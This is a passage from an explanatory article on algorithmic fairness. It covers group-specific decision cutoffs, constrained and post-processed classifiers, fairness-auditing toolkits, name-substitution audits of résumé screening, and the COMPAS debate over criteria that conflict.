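Suppose the scores are calibrated, so that somebody with score q is qualified with probability q. Rejecting this person adds q errors on average. Selecting them adds 1 − q, plus 0.2 if they belong to A or minus 0.2 if they belong to B. Selection therefore gives the lower total when q is above 0.6 in A and above 0.4 in B, and these two cutoffs replace the single cutoff of 0.5.

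*Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (2021) shows that, in general, the most accurate classifier under a limit on the selection gap moves each group's cutoff by λ divided by twice the group's share of the population. The cutoff moves more for smaller groups because each member has more influence on the group's rate. If B made up a quarter of the applicants, the same λ would lower its cutoff to 0.3 and raise A's only to about 0.57.

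The following 2,000 applicants show what the change does:

| Score | Applicants in A | Applicants in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 300 | 500 |
| 0.45 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.80 | 500 | 300 |

With one cutoff at 0.5, the model selects 60% of A and 40% of B and misclassifies 25% of applicants. With cutoffs of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, it selects 50% of each group, and the error rate rises to 26%. The change hurts the 100 members of A with a score of 0.55, because the model now rejects them and instead selects 100 members of B with a score of 0.45. Closing the 20-point gap adds only one point of error because the model reverses only the decisions closest to the original cutoff.

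Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, prove that group-specific cutoffs are the most accurate way to meet a limit on the selection gap or ratio if the decision rule may use the group. Once the two selection rates are fixed, selecting the people with the highest probabilities in each group produces the fewest errors. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) shows that weighting errors differently for each group during training can reach the same optimum. With perfect information about probabilities, it therefore makes no difference whether the correction happens during training or afterwards.

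### Finding the price

The right penalty for breaking each limit isn't known in advance, so Agarwal and colleagues find it through a two-player game. In each round, one player sets a penalty for every limit, raising it where the last model exceeded the limit and lowering it where the model's gap was below the limit. The other player uses the learning algorithm to train a new model on the reweighted examples. The game stops when neither player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy.

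The result is a randomized classifier, which keeps the models from every round and picks one at random for each decision. Randomness helps because a small change in the penalty weight can cause a large change in the model. In the example, any weight slightly below 0.05 leaves the gap at 20 points, and any weight slightly above it removes the gap entirely. If the limit is five points, the best fixed pair of cutoffs has no gap and a 26% error rate. Using the original model for a quarter of decisions, chosen at random, and the corrected one for the rest gives a gap of exactly five points and an error rate of 25.75%.

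The drawback is that two identical applicants can receive different decisions. Developers who don't want this can try a grid of penalty weights and keep the single model with the best trade-off. This is practical for two groups, where demographic parity requires searching over one number. With four groups, demographic parity requires searching over three numbers and equalized odds over six, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too computationally demanding.

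Their guarantee is that the final classifier's error rate is close to that of the best randomized classifier that meets the limits, and that its gaps exceed the limits by only a small amount. Both margins shrink as the data grow, but the margin on the gaps depends on the size of each group. For most kinds of model, that margin shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so halving it takes four times as many people from the smallest group. A developer with a million records from the majority and 500 from a minority still has a weak guarantee on the minority's gap.

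The proof also assumes that the learner finds the best model for every set of weights, which standard training of a neural network, or even a decision tree, doesn't guarantee. With two groups, a cap of 10 on the sum of the penalty multipliers and a tolerance of 0.01, the worst-case bound is about 26 million rounds, and the gap could still exceed its limit by about 0.1. In the experiments, the classifiers still came close to the best available trade-offs on the training data.

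Because the protected attribute enters only through the weights, the finished models do not need it when they make decisions.

Predictive parity and calibration do not fit this scheme. Both concern the people whom the model selects or who receive a given score, and that set changes whenever the model changes, so no fixed charge per person can represent the gap. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, get around the difficulty by first fixing a range for the rate itself. The requirement that at least 70% of the people selected from a group be qualified, for instance, is the same as

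P(Y = 1 and D = 1 | G = A) − 0.7 × P(D = 1 | G = A) ≥ 0.

Both terms are now averages over everyone in the group, so each selected person can again carry a fixed penalty. The algorithm handles predictive parity by solving a set of these problems with different ranges, and its accuracy is guaranteed to be near-optimal.

### Real limits with smooth training

The reduction trains a complete model in every round, which takes a lot of computation for neural networks. Gradient training would be faster, but the flat selection rates again give no useful gradient. Cotter and colleagues observed that only the player who adjusts the model needs gradients, since the player who sets the penalties only has to measure the gap. Their method therefore gives the model player a smooth upper bound on each gap, called a proxy constraint, while the penalty player uses the actual counts. If the smooth version exaggerates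 a gap, the penalty falls until the model just meets the real limit. In earlier methods, both players use the smooth version, so the final model satisfies a substitute limit that may be stricter or looser than the one the developer wanted.

This means the players no longer have exactly opposed goals. Cotter and colleagues prove that a weaker kind of equilibrium still gives a nearly optimal classifier that nearly meets the limits, again assuming a procedure that can find the best model for given penalty weights. They also show how to reduce the final mixture, which might contain hundreds of models, to at most one more model than there are limits, so two limits require at most three models. In practice they replace the ideal procedure with ordinary gradient training, so the guarantee no longer strictly applies.

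### When the model cannot see the group

A model without access to the group cannot apply two cutoffs directly and can only respond to features that correlate with the group. *The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) shows that the best rule in this case still adjusts the cutoff, but by an amount that depends on each person's features. In the worked example, with a penalty weight of 0.1, a person whose features suggest a 90% chance of belonging to A faces an average penalty of 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.16, which puts the cutoff at 0.58. A person with a 10% chance faces a cutoff of 0.42, and if the features give no information about the group, the cutoff stays at 0.5. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends these individual cutoffs to several protected attributes at once.

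These adjustments can hurt the people they are meant to help. Lipton and colleagues built an artificial hiring data set in which past hiring depended only on work experience. Women averaged about five years of experience and men about 11, and women tended to have longer hair. A model trained to equalize selection rates without using sex as an input learned to favor long hair. It rejected some short-haired women whom the unconstrained model would have selected, and it selected some long-haired men over better-qualified applicants.

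The researchers prove that, at the same selection rates, a group-blind model is never more accurate than group-specific cutoffs. They also point out a perverse incentive to add features that predict the group but are irrelevant to the job, because these make the correction more precise and so improve the constrained model's performance. If the features identify the group perfectly, the blind model can reproduce the two cutoffs exactly, treating the groups differently while formally complying with a ban on using the attribute. This is a strong argument that blindness at decision time protects people less than it appears to, although it doesn't settle whether openly using group-specific cutoffs is lawful.

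### Adjusting a finished model

If group membership is known at decision time, a developer can leave training unchanged and choose a cutoff for each group afterwards. This is easy for demographic parity, since any target selection rate corresponds to some cutoff in each group. Equalized odds is harder because one cutoff per group has to match both the true positive rate and the false positive rate across groups.

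Hardt and colleagues solve this problem with receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves, which plot a model's true-positive rate against its false-positive rate for every possible cutoff. A very strict cutoff selects nobody and gives the point (0, 0), while a very lenient one selects everybody and gives (1, 1). Each group has its own curve. Equal opportunity requires only that the two groups have the same true-positive rate, so with continuous scores one fixed cutoff per group is enough. Equalized odds also requires the same false-positive rate, so both groups must be at the same point, which fixed cutoffs can achieve only where the curves meet. As *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) notes, some pairs of curves meet only at the two useless endpoints, and three or more curves are very unlikely to share any other point.

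The solution is to mix two cutoffs at random, which gives a point on the straight line between them. Suppose the model works better for A than for B. At a false-positive rate of 20%, it finds 85% of the qualified people in A but only 70% in B. To match B, the developer picks two other cutoffs for A:

| Cutoff for A | False-positive rate | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5% | 55% |
| Lenient | 50% | 100% |
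| Strict two-thirds of the time, lenient one-third | 20% | 70% |

Members of A who score above the strict cutoff are always selected, and those below the lenient cutoff never are. Those in between have a one-in-three chance, whatever their score. Without improving anything for B, this lottery makes the model as inaccurate for A as it already was for B.

More generally, the points that equalized odds allows lie beneath every group's curve, so the group with the worst predictions limits how accurate decisions can be for every group. This limit is why Hardt and colleagues see equalized odds as an incentive to collect better data. Until the developer does so, the method makes decisions less accurate for some people without making them more accurate for anyone else.

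In principle, imposing the constraint after training need not increase the loss. Hardt and colleagues prove that the best classifier under equalized odds can be built from the best unconstrained score and group membership. If the available score is only close to the best, the extra loss is at most 2√2 times the largest difference between the two scores' selection rates, compared at the same cutoff among people with the same group and label. A difference of 0.02 would add at most about 0.06. Agarwal and colleagues object that, with an imperfect score, post-processing may miss the most accurate fair classifier, which training under the constraint could find.

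### A fixed test or a learned one

Adversarial debiasing and the reduction are both two-player games in which the model is penalized for differences between groups. Menon and Williamson show that the selection gap measures how well the group can be predicted from the decisions, which is also the fact behind Madras and colleagues' proof in the previous section. Limiting the selection gap therefore limits how well an adversary can do by predicting "A" for everyone selected and "B" for everyone rejected.

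This fixed adversary always detects the gap it measures, and a developer can state the limit on that gap in percentage points. A trained adversary has neither advantage. The one in the previous section had a loss only 1% below chance even though the gap was 12 points.

However, a constraint limits only the gaps it specifies. In the example with 2,000 applicants, both groups have a selection rate of 50%, but their scores still differ. An employer who later raised both cutoffs to 0.7 would select 50% of A and 30% of B. An adversary trained on the scores could have detected that difference. Constraints work better when the decision rule is settled and the relevant gap is known, while an adversary is more useful when others will reuse the scores in ways the developer cannot foresee.

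### Constrained training of neural networks

In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2026) reviewed recent algorithms for training neural networks under constraints and found none with a convergence guarantee for the full problem. The loss and the constraints are non-convex, can have sharp corners, and are estimated from small random batches during training. Every existing proof assumes that at least one of these difficulties is absent.

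The researchers compared four algorithms that come close. The augmented Lagrangian method adds two penalties for breaking each limit, one proportional to the violation and one that grows with its square. A smoothed version of this method also discourages abrupt changes in the weights. The switching subgradient method checks the limit at every step, then reduces the violation if it is too large and the prediction loss otherwise. Stochastic Ghost solves a small optimization problem at each step to find a direction that lowers the loss while respecting an approximation of the limits.

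The first test used census records of 17,917 people in Oklahoma to predict whether a person's income was above $50,000, with race reduced to white and non-white. The limit of 0.005 applied to the difference between the groups' average prediction losses, which is smooth enough for gradient training, and not to selection rates. The table compares the four algorithms with ordinary training and with a penalty for unequal accuracy. The validation figures are averages over five runs and the test figures over ten. The last column is the average distance of the two groups' selection rates from their mean.

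| | Validation loss | Violation of the limit (validation) | Test error | Selection-rate difference (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.406 | 0.020 | 20.9% | 0.098 |
| Penalty | 0.539 | 0.004 | 21.1% | 0.091 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.445 | 0.007 | 24.4% | 0.058 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 0.447 | 0.007 | 22.3% | 0.083 |
| Switching subgradient | 0.567 | 0.003 | 21.2% | 0.103 |
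| Stochastic Ghost | 0.475 | 0.015 | 23.9% | 0.086 |

Both augmented Lagrangian methods met the limit on the training data, but their results shifted in one direction on the test data. A violation of 0.007 is larger than the limit itself. Such a tight limit may also be impossible to verify with validation and test sets of only 1,792 people each, because chance alone can easily shift the difference between two groups' average losses by more than 0.005. Stochastic Ghost varied most from run to run. The paper lists two settings for it, so its validation and test figures may not describe the same configuration.

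Of the four algorithms, the switching method stayed closest to its limit, but its gap in selection rates was slightly larger than that of ordinary training. Its loss was also high, given that an untrained network starts at about 0.7. The model gave most people middling probabilities, which made the average losses similar in both groups, but applying a cutoff still separated the groups as before. Meeting the limit on the loss therefore didn't reduce the selection gap, just as zero covariance may not.

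A second test used records from Virginia, with five categories of marital status and a looser limit of 0.05. Ordinary training exceeded the limit for widowed, divorced and never-married people. Three constrained algorithms mostly stayed within the limits (the test did not include the plain augmented Lagrangian method). A penalty met every limit on the training data but eventually broke the one for divorced people on the test data. Its results were otherwise comparable, so the main advantage of constraints here was easier tuning. With a penalty, a developer has to find the right weight by trial and error. Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.4 cut the average largest violation on the validation data from 0.030 to 0.001.

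*Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) addresses limits that hold in training but fail on new data by giving the two players different data sets. The model player learns from the training set, while the penalty player checks the real limits on a separate validation set, so a model that meets them only by memorizing its training examples is still penalized. Holding out the validation set leaves fewer examples for learning, which hurts most where a group has few to begin with.

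## Bias-detection tools: what they compute and what they must be told

Developers who use an adversary or a constraint still need a bias-detection tool to measure the result, because a limit that holds on the training data can fail on new people. The tool's calculations are simple, and most of the difficulty is in the choices somebody has to make before running them.

### What goes in

Bias-detection tools usually take a table with one row per person, giving the model's score or decision, the true label and the protected attribute. If the table has scores, the user must also supply a cutoff. Selection rates and impact ratios require only the decisions and the groups. Predictive parity also requires true labels for the people selected, while true-positive and false-positive rates require them for everyone. An employer seldom learns how a rejected applicant would have performed, so error rates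 usually come from historical test data rather than a deployed system's records.

The user must also specify which outcome is good for the person. In a model that predicts reoffending, a "positive" prediction is unfavorable. Reversing the favorable label can change the conclusion. For example, the arrest-record ban described earlier has an impact ratio of 0.94 when calculated from the share of applicants who remain eligible, but Hispanic applicants are 2.5 times as likely to be disqualified.

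### Four toolkits and their conventions

IBM's toolkit, described in *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), has the widest selection, with more than 71 metrics and nine methods for reducing bias. The user names a privileged group, and the metrics compare the unprivileged group with it as a difference or a ratio. Some metrics can be computed without a model. In the test set of the Adult census data, for example, 10.9% of women and 30.0% of men are high earners, so the labels alone give a ratio of 0.36.

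One of its metrics, the average odds difference, is the mean of the gap in true-positive rates and the gap in false-positive rates, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. If women's true-positive rate is 10 points below men's and their false-positive rate is 10 points above, the average is zero, although the model breaks both conditions of equalized odds. Fairlearn, a library that began at Microsoft, reports the larger of the two gaps by default, in this case 0.10. It also defaults to comparing the groups with the highest and lowest rates, so the user does not have to name a privileged group.

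Aequitas, from the University of Chicago, is for policymakers as well as programmers. It divides each group's rate by that of a reference group, which may be the largest group, the one with the lowest rate or a historically favored one (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018). If the four-fifths rule is the standard, a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 passes. The upper limit is 1/0.8, so swapping the two groups does not change the result.

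Some of the terms in Aequitas can mislead. "Predicted prevalence" means the selection rate, while "predicted positive rate" means a group's share of everyone selected, which depends on the group's size. The Aequitas paper also uses "demographic parity" to mean that these shares are equal, rather than the selection rates.

OxonFair, from the University of Oxford, reports overall performance, each group's performance and standard fairness metrics. In *OxonFair*, Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) recommend looking mainly at each group's results, which directly reveal harms such as low accuracy. This is good advice because a 12-point gap in selection rates could mean rates of 50% and 38% or of 90% and 78%.

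| | Usual comparison | Form | Built-in correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Fairness 360 | Unprivileged group with privileged group | Difference or ratio | Before, during or after training |
| Fairlearn | Highest group with lowest | Difference or ratio | Before, during or after training |
| Aequitas | Each group with a reference group | Ratio | Some methods, added after the 2018 release |
| OxonFair | Each group's own results, plus standard gaps | User's choice | A separate cutoff for each group |

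Fairlearn is under more active development than IBM's toolkit. The package index piwheels lists version 0.14.0 of *fairlearn*, from June 2026, but no version of IBM's *aif360* newer than 0.6.1, from April 2024.

Fairlearn's corrections include Agarwal and colleagues' reduction and Hardt and colleagues' post-processing. Delaney and colleagues used the reduction to train a decision tree on the Adult data. The tree memorized its training examples, so an audit on those examples would have shown 100% accuracy and no gap in true-positive rates, but on new data the gap was 8.8 points. OxonFair chose its cutoffs on held-out data, and its gap on new data was 1.1 points. However, OxonFair's search slows sharply as groups are added, from under a second for four groups to 43 seconds for five.

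A gap measured on a sample also needs a margin of error. The bootstrap supplies one by recalculating the gap on many random resamples of the data and reporting the range that covers, say, 95% of the results. Fairlearn includes this feature, and its *v0.12.0* release notes mention a fix for people whose group is missing from the data. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a framework for checking medical models before use, adds a rule for reading the range. A model passes if the whole range is within the limit, fails if the whole range is outside it, and otherwise gets an inconclusive result. According to the paper, AI Fairness 360, Fairlearn and Aequitas have no such rule, so users can treat a gap that falls within the limit by chance as a pass.

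### The census experiment under other measures

Zhang and colleagues aimed for equalized odds on the Adult data and nearly achieved it. They also published the full confusion matrices, so readers can calculate the other criteria. "Selected" here means the model predicted an income above $50,000.

| | Women, before | Men, before | Women, after | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 445/5,421 = 8.2% | 2,759/10,860 = 25.4% | 640/5,421 = 11.8% | 2,373/10,860 = 21.9% |
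| True-positive rate | 325/590 = 55.1% | 2,062/3,256 = 63.3% | 327/590 = 55.4% | 1,840/3,256 = 56.5% |
| False-positive rate | 120/4,831 = 2.5% | 697/7,604 = 9.2% | 313/4,831 = 6.5% | 533/7,604 = 7.0% |
| High earners among those selected | 325/445 = 73.0% | 2,062/2,759 = 74.7% | 327/640 = 51.1% | 1,840/2,373 = 77.5% |

The gaps between women and men follow from these rates:

| | Before | After |
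|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio (women/men) | 8.2/25.4 = 0.32 | 11.8/21.9 = 0.54 |
| Gap in true-positive rates | 8.2 points | 1.1 points |
| Gap in false-positive rates | 6.7 points | 0.5 points |
| Gap in predictive parity | 1.7 points | 26.4 points |

A tool set to equalized odds would report that debiasing succeeded, while one set to the four-fifths rule would report a failure both before and after debiasing, though a smaller one after. Predictive parity held before debiasing, when the gap was small and easily explained by chance, but did not hold afterwards. Nearly half of the women the debiased model labels as high earners are not high earners, compared with 22% of the men. All these results are correct, and the next section proves that such conflicts are unavoidable when base rates differ.

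Only the separate rates for each group, not a gap or ratio between them, show the leveling down described earlier, in which high-earning men's chance of selection fell from 63% to 57% while women's stayed at 55%.

Which gap looks larger also depends on whether the tool reports differences or ratios. Before debiasing, the true-positive rates of men and women differed by 8.2 percentage points and their false-positive rates by 6.7. The order reverses with ratios, because they magnify gaps between small rates. Women's true-positive rate was 0.87 of men's, which passes the four-fifths standard, while their false-positive rate was 0.27 of men's, which falls far below it.

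Aequitas includes a decision tree to help users choose among its metrics. Saleiro and colleagues designed the tree with policymakers after early users complained that there were too many metrics and no guidance on which suited their problem. The choice depends mainly on whether the model's decision helps or hurts the person selected. If it helps, as with housing assistance, the user should worry about people the model wrongly misses, and if it hurts, as with an inspection that could lead to fines, about people it wrongly selects.

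That advice narrows the choice but doesn't settle it. Suppose a tax office used the census model to decide whom to audit. Being selected would be a burden, so false positives would matter, but Aequitas can measure them by either the false-positive rate or the false-discovery rate (the share of selected people who are low earners).

| Women's rate divided by men's | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.27 (fail) | 0.92 (pass) |
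| False-discovery rate | 1.07 (pass) | 2.18 (fail) |

Debiasing reverses both results, so a user who has correctly decided to focus on false positives can still conclude either that debiasing removed bias from the model or that it introduced it.

### Changing only the name

Comparing a model's results across groups doesn't show whether the protected attribute itself influenced them. A substitution test changes the attribute, or something that signals it, keeps everything else the same and runs the model again. The test needs no labels, because the model should treat people with the same qualifications the same way.

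In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Brookings Institution), Wilson and Caliskan (2025) describe their own study, which used this design. They gave each of 554 résumés first names associated with Black women, Black men, white women or white men, always with the last name Williams. They then used three language models to measure how closely each résumé matched 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They selected the closest 10% for each job and tested whether any group appeared more often than chance would explain. The three models and nine occupations gave 27 tests.

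Men's names did better in 51.9% of the tests and women's in 11.1%, with no significant difference in the rest. White names did better in 85.1% and Black names in 8.6%. (One test in 27 is 3.7%, so the racial percentages must either rest on more comparisons than the article describes or contain an error.)

Although men's names had an overall advantage, Black men's names did better than Black women's in only 14.8% of tests and never did better than white men's. An audit of gender alone would not have shown that Black men fared worst.

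The study is strong evidence that these models respond to names, but weaker evidence that they respond to race itself. To mirror the US population, the researchers chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black men's names, so the models may partly have favored familiar names. The test also used openly available models in a simulation, not a commercial screening product. Wilson and Caliskan mention an Amazon recruiting tool that penalized graduates of women's colleges, a bias that a name test would not detect because it changes only the name.

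### Auditing one decision at a time

A rejected applicant may want to know whether the protected attribute changed their own result. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes an audit that scores each person twice:

Δ = s(x) − s(x′).

Here s(x) is the person's actual score, and s(x′) is the score after replacing their protected attributes with those of the privileged group. The audit flags the decision if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. In one example from the Adult data, an applicant who scored 28.1 would have scored 66.3 and advanced after this replacement.

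On these data, the audit flagged 8.0% of decisions, and 0.9% were rejections that would have been acceptances. Reviewing the 1% of decisions with the largest shifts found half of these rejections, while selecting people by group required reviewing 32% to find as many. The advantage shrinks for the harder cases, since finding 90% of them required reviewing 54% of all decisions. Barach also reports that the size of the shift identifies flagged decisions almost perfectly, but this is close to circular because the same two scores determine both the shift and the flag.

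The choice of privileged group needs care. Barach reports that protected attributes raised men's scores by 7.5 points on average and lowered women's by 8.0, and treats the match between these figures and the gap in selection rates as evidence that the method works. But replacing a man's sex with "male" changes nothing, so the 7.5 points must come from race or age. Age is the more likely source, because the audit treats people under 40 as privileged on the grounds that US law protects older workers, while older people tend to earn more in census data.

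The audit also depends on a list of which features count as proxies and which as merit. When Barach reversed every flagged decision, the impact ratio for sex rose from 0.08 to only 0.45, because education and working hours, which the audit treats as merit, also differ between the sexes. Similarly, a model trained on criminal-justice records had an impact ratio for race of 0.65, but race itself lowered Black defendants' scores by only 1.2 points on average. Most of the gap came through other inputs, such as prior offenses. The problem would therefore look much smaller to someone measuring the effect of race alone than to someone comparing the groups' outcomes.

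### Auditing with few queries

An outside auditor may have no access to the company's data and may have to submit test cases to the model, each at some cost. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, propose checking the evidence after every case and stopping as soon as it is strong enough. They calculate

Λ = log(L₁ / L₀),

where L₁ is the highest probability that any gap above the permitted limit gives to the observed decisions, and L₀ is the highest that any gap within the limit gives. The auditor declares a violation when Λ reaches 2.77, which means that the decisions fit a violation 16 times as well as compliance. A value of −1.56 or less, which favors compliance by nearly five to one, ends the audit with a pass. If neither happens within 4,000 queries, or before the test cases run out, the result is inconclusive.

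The table gives the results for one neural network per data set, with a limit of 0.05 and 20 runs for each test.

| | True gap | Average queries | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, demographic parity | 0.172 | 191 | 100% |
| California census, demographic parity | 0.092 | 2,349 | 75% |
| California census, equal opportunity | 0.020 | 2,711 | 70% |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 0.075 | 2,751 | 20% |

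All the other runs were inconclusive. About 200 queries were enough to expose a large gap, but thousands were often too few to settle a case near the limit. Equal opportunity is harder to test because only people with a positive label count, which leaves fewer test cases. The two stopping values come from a simpler kind of test and do not guarantee a particular error rate here.

When the auditor could see the model's internal scores, testing demographic parity on the California data took an average of 708 queries instead of 2,349. But the auditor then tests the gap between the groups' average scores, which, like the covariance in the previous section, can differ from the gap in decisions.

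### Auditing data before training

Some tools check the training data for possible bias before the model is built. *Data AUDIT* (2023) screens medical images by measuring the utility and detectability of every recorded attribute, such as the patient's sex or the type of camera. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label, and detectability is how easily a model can recover the attribute from the image. An attribute that is high on both is a likely shortcut, which a model could use in place of the signs of disease. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) extends the method, under the name G-AUDIT, to other kinds of data.

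In August 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* described results from researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. In a set of medical images, image height, image width and year of collection had the highest risk scores. In health-record text, the doctor's specialty carried more risk than the patient's sex or race for several tasks. An audit limited to protected attributes would have missed the doctor's specialty and all three image attributes. The method can only assess attributes that somebody has recorded, and a high score is only a hypothesis about what a model might learn.

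*FairSense-AgentiX* (2026) uses AI agents to analyze text and images for fairness risks. This extends auditing to material that has no table of decisions and labels, but the agents' judgments may themselves be biased so, unlike a selection rate, they need to be checked for bias.

### Why two tools disagree about one model

Bellibatlu and colleagues ran RISED and Fairlearn on the same model, which predicted medical events in a set of artificial patients. Both tools measured how well the model ranked patients within each group, using the chance that a patient who had the event scored higher than one who did not. Fairlearn compared racial groups and found a gap of 0.031. RISED also compared groups by sex, age and insurance, and found a gap of 0.059. RISED's limit is 0.05, so the model is under the limit when only race is compared and over it when the other attributes are included.

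The larger figure is also hard to interpret. It compares patients aged 75 and over (0.923) with patients whose race is "other" (0.982). The same person can belong to both groups, and RISED's own definition applies the limit to one attribute at a time. Age was the model's strongest predictor, but it helps little in ranking people who are all old, so some of the gap would exist even if the model treated every age group equally well.

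Small groups make such gaps larger. In a national health survey, RISED found a gap of 0.328 between the best-ranked and worst-ranked groups, but two of the racial groups had only about 14 and 26 people in the test data. Without them, the gap fell to 0.221. Comparing the highest group with the lowest is especially vulnerable because each additional small group is another chance for an extreme result. Sample size also matters when comparing only two groups. The debiased census model's impact ratio of 0.54 has a 95% range of about 0.50 to 0.59. With a hundredth as many people, the same ratio would have a range of roughly 0.24 to 1.21, which includes perfect parity.

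The choice of fairness criterion can determine whether a tool reports bias, even with the same people and groups. Pitsiorlas and colleagues used the reduction to train a model on the Adult data for demographic parity. The model's selection rates differed between groups by only 0.4 percentage points, but its true-positive rates differed by 32 points.

The cutoff matters for a similar reason. An auditor who doesn't know the cutoff in use is testing a different decision rule. In the example with 2,000 applicants, the groups had equal selection rates at one pair of cutoffs and rates of 50% and 30% at another. On the artificial patients, moving the cutoff by five points changed about 2% of decisions, but moving it from 0.5 to 0.1 changed 20%.

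Missing group data can hide a gap large enough to fail the four-fifths rule. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, with selection rates of 50% and 38%, for an impact ratio of 0.76. The auditor doesn't know who belongs to which group and guesses from names, correctly for 80% of each group. The guessed group A then contains 800 people from A and 200 from B, of whom the model selected 400 + 76 = 476. The guessed group B contains 200 people from A and 800 from B, of whom it selected 100 + 304 = 404. The apparent ratio is 404/476, or 0.85, so the model passes. If the guesses are wrong at different rates for selected and rejected people, the error could also exaggerate the gap. OxonFair can use guessed groups when it applies its cutoffs, but it checks the result against the true groups on validation data, which is sensible where such data exist.

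Finally, tools may estimate the same criterion in different ways. This is a particular problem for models that predict an amount, such as an insurance cost, because there is no selection rate to count and the tool has to compare whole distributions. Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2024), in *On the Consistency of Fairness Measurement Methods for Regression Tasks*, trained 22 models on each of three tasks and checked whether different estimators agreed on which models were fairer. Two estimators of demographic parity had correlations of at least 0.9 on all three tasks. Another pair had a correlation of 0.88 for student grades but only 0.25 for insurance costs. For two estimators of equalized odds, the correlation was 0.83 for grades, 0.50 for crime rates and −0.31 for insurance costs. With only 22 models, the negative figure is not statistically significant, so it is better evidence of no agreement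 than of opposite rankings. Still, a researcher could make a debiasing method look better or worse by choosing a different estimator.

### What predictions cannot reveal

More data would fix several of these problems, but not a biased label. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and the records label 500 people in A and 300 in B as qualified. A model that reproduces these labels exactly has a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of zero in both groups, and everyone it selects is labeled qualified. It therefore satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity, even if those labels are biased.

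Now suppose that B really has 500 qualified people, and past managers failed to recognize 200 of them. A qualified member of B then has only a 60% chance of selection, against 100% in A. But the table of decisions, labels and groups is the same as it would be if the labels were right, so any tool that uses only this table must produce the same result in both cases. Demographic parity does show a gap, with selection rates of 50% in A and 30% in B, but it cannot show whether the gap comes from the labels or from a real difference in qualifications.

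Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a health-care model that predicted spending as a stand-in for need. Because patients with less access to care spend less, the model gave Black patients scores that were too low for their health, yet it passed a calibration check against the spending label. They propose comparing the scores with a measure of need from outside the training data, such as a nurse's assessment of urgency. They had no such measure for any of the seven medical data sets they analyzed in full, and the substitutes they tried gave conflicting results. For hospital readmissions, the correlation between score and need was 0.15 when they used the recorded outcome to represent need and 0.76 when they used the number of earlier hospital stays. The higher figure is partly circular, because the model used earlier stays as an input.

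## What can be proved about criteria that conflict

The best-known conflict between fairness criteria concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Courts across the United States use it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and looked for new arrests over the following two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats any score above 4 as "higher risk" and gives these counts, from which the rates follow:

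| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| True-positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| New arrests among those labeled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had labeled Black defendants higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased. Northpointe, which developed it, replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity because the label was about equally reliable in both groups. The share of defendants labeled higher risk who were arrested again was 63% in one group and 59% in the other, a borderline statistically significant difference.

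Both sides had measured something real, although *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its data. The mistake inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. It affects the predictive values but has little effect on the false-positive and false-negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

### One equation behind both findings

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that the two findings are connected. Take a group with base rate p. True positives make up p × TPR of the group, where TPR is the true-positive rate, and false positives make up (1 − p) × FPR, where FPR is the false-positive rate. The predictive value, PPV, is the share of selected people who are truly positive, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. Combining these facts gives

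FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

In any yes-or-no decision, two groups with the same predictive value and true-positive rate but different base rates must have different false-positive rates.

In the two-group example from the first section, the base rates are 50% in A and 30% in B, and the model has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% in both. Its predictive value is 80% in A but only 63% in B. To raise B's predictive value to 80% while still finding 240 of its 300 qualified applicants, the model would have to select only 60 unqualified ones instead of 140. B's false-positive rate would then fall from 20% to 60/700, or 8.6%, which breaks equalized odds. If the false-positive rate stayed at 20%, B's predictive value would be only 300/440, or 68%, even if the model found every qualified applicant.

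If COMPAS had made errors about white defendants at the same rates as about Black defendants, only 51% of the white defendants labeled higher risk would have been arrested again, compared with 63% of the Black defendants. Critics could then have called the label unreliable for white people. When predictive values are equal, the equation fixes only the ratio of the false-positive rate to the true-positive rate, which must be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The false-positive rates that ProPublica found differed by more than that factor because COMPAS also had a higher true-positive rate for Black defendants.

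### The same conflict in scores

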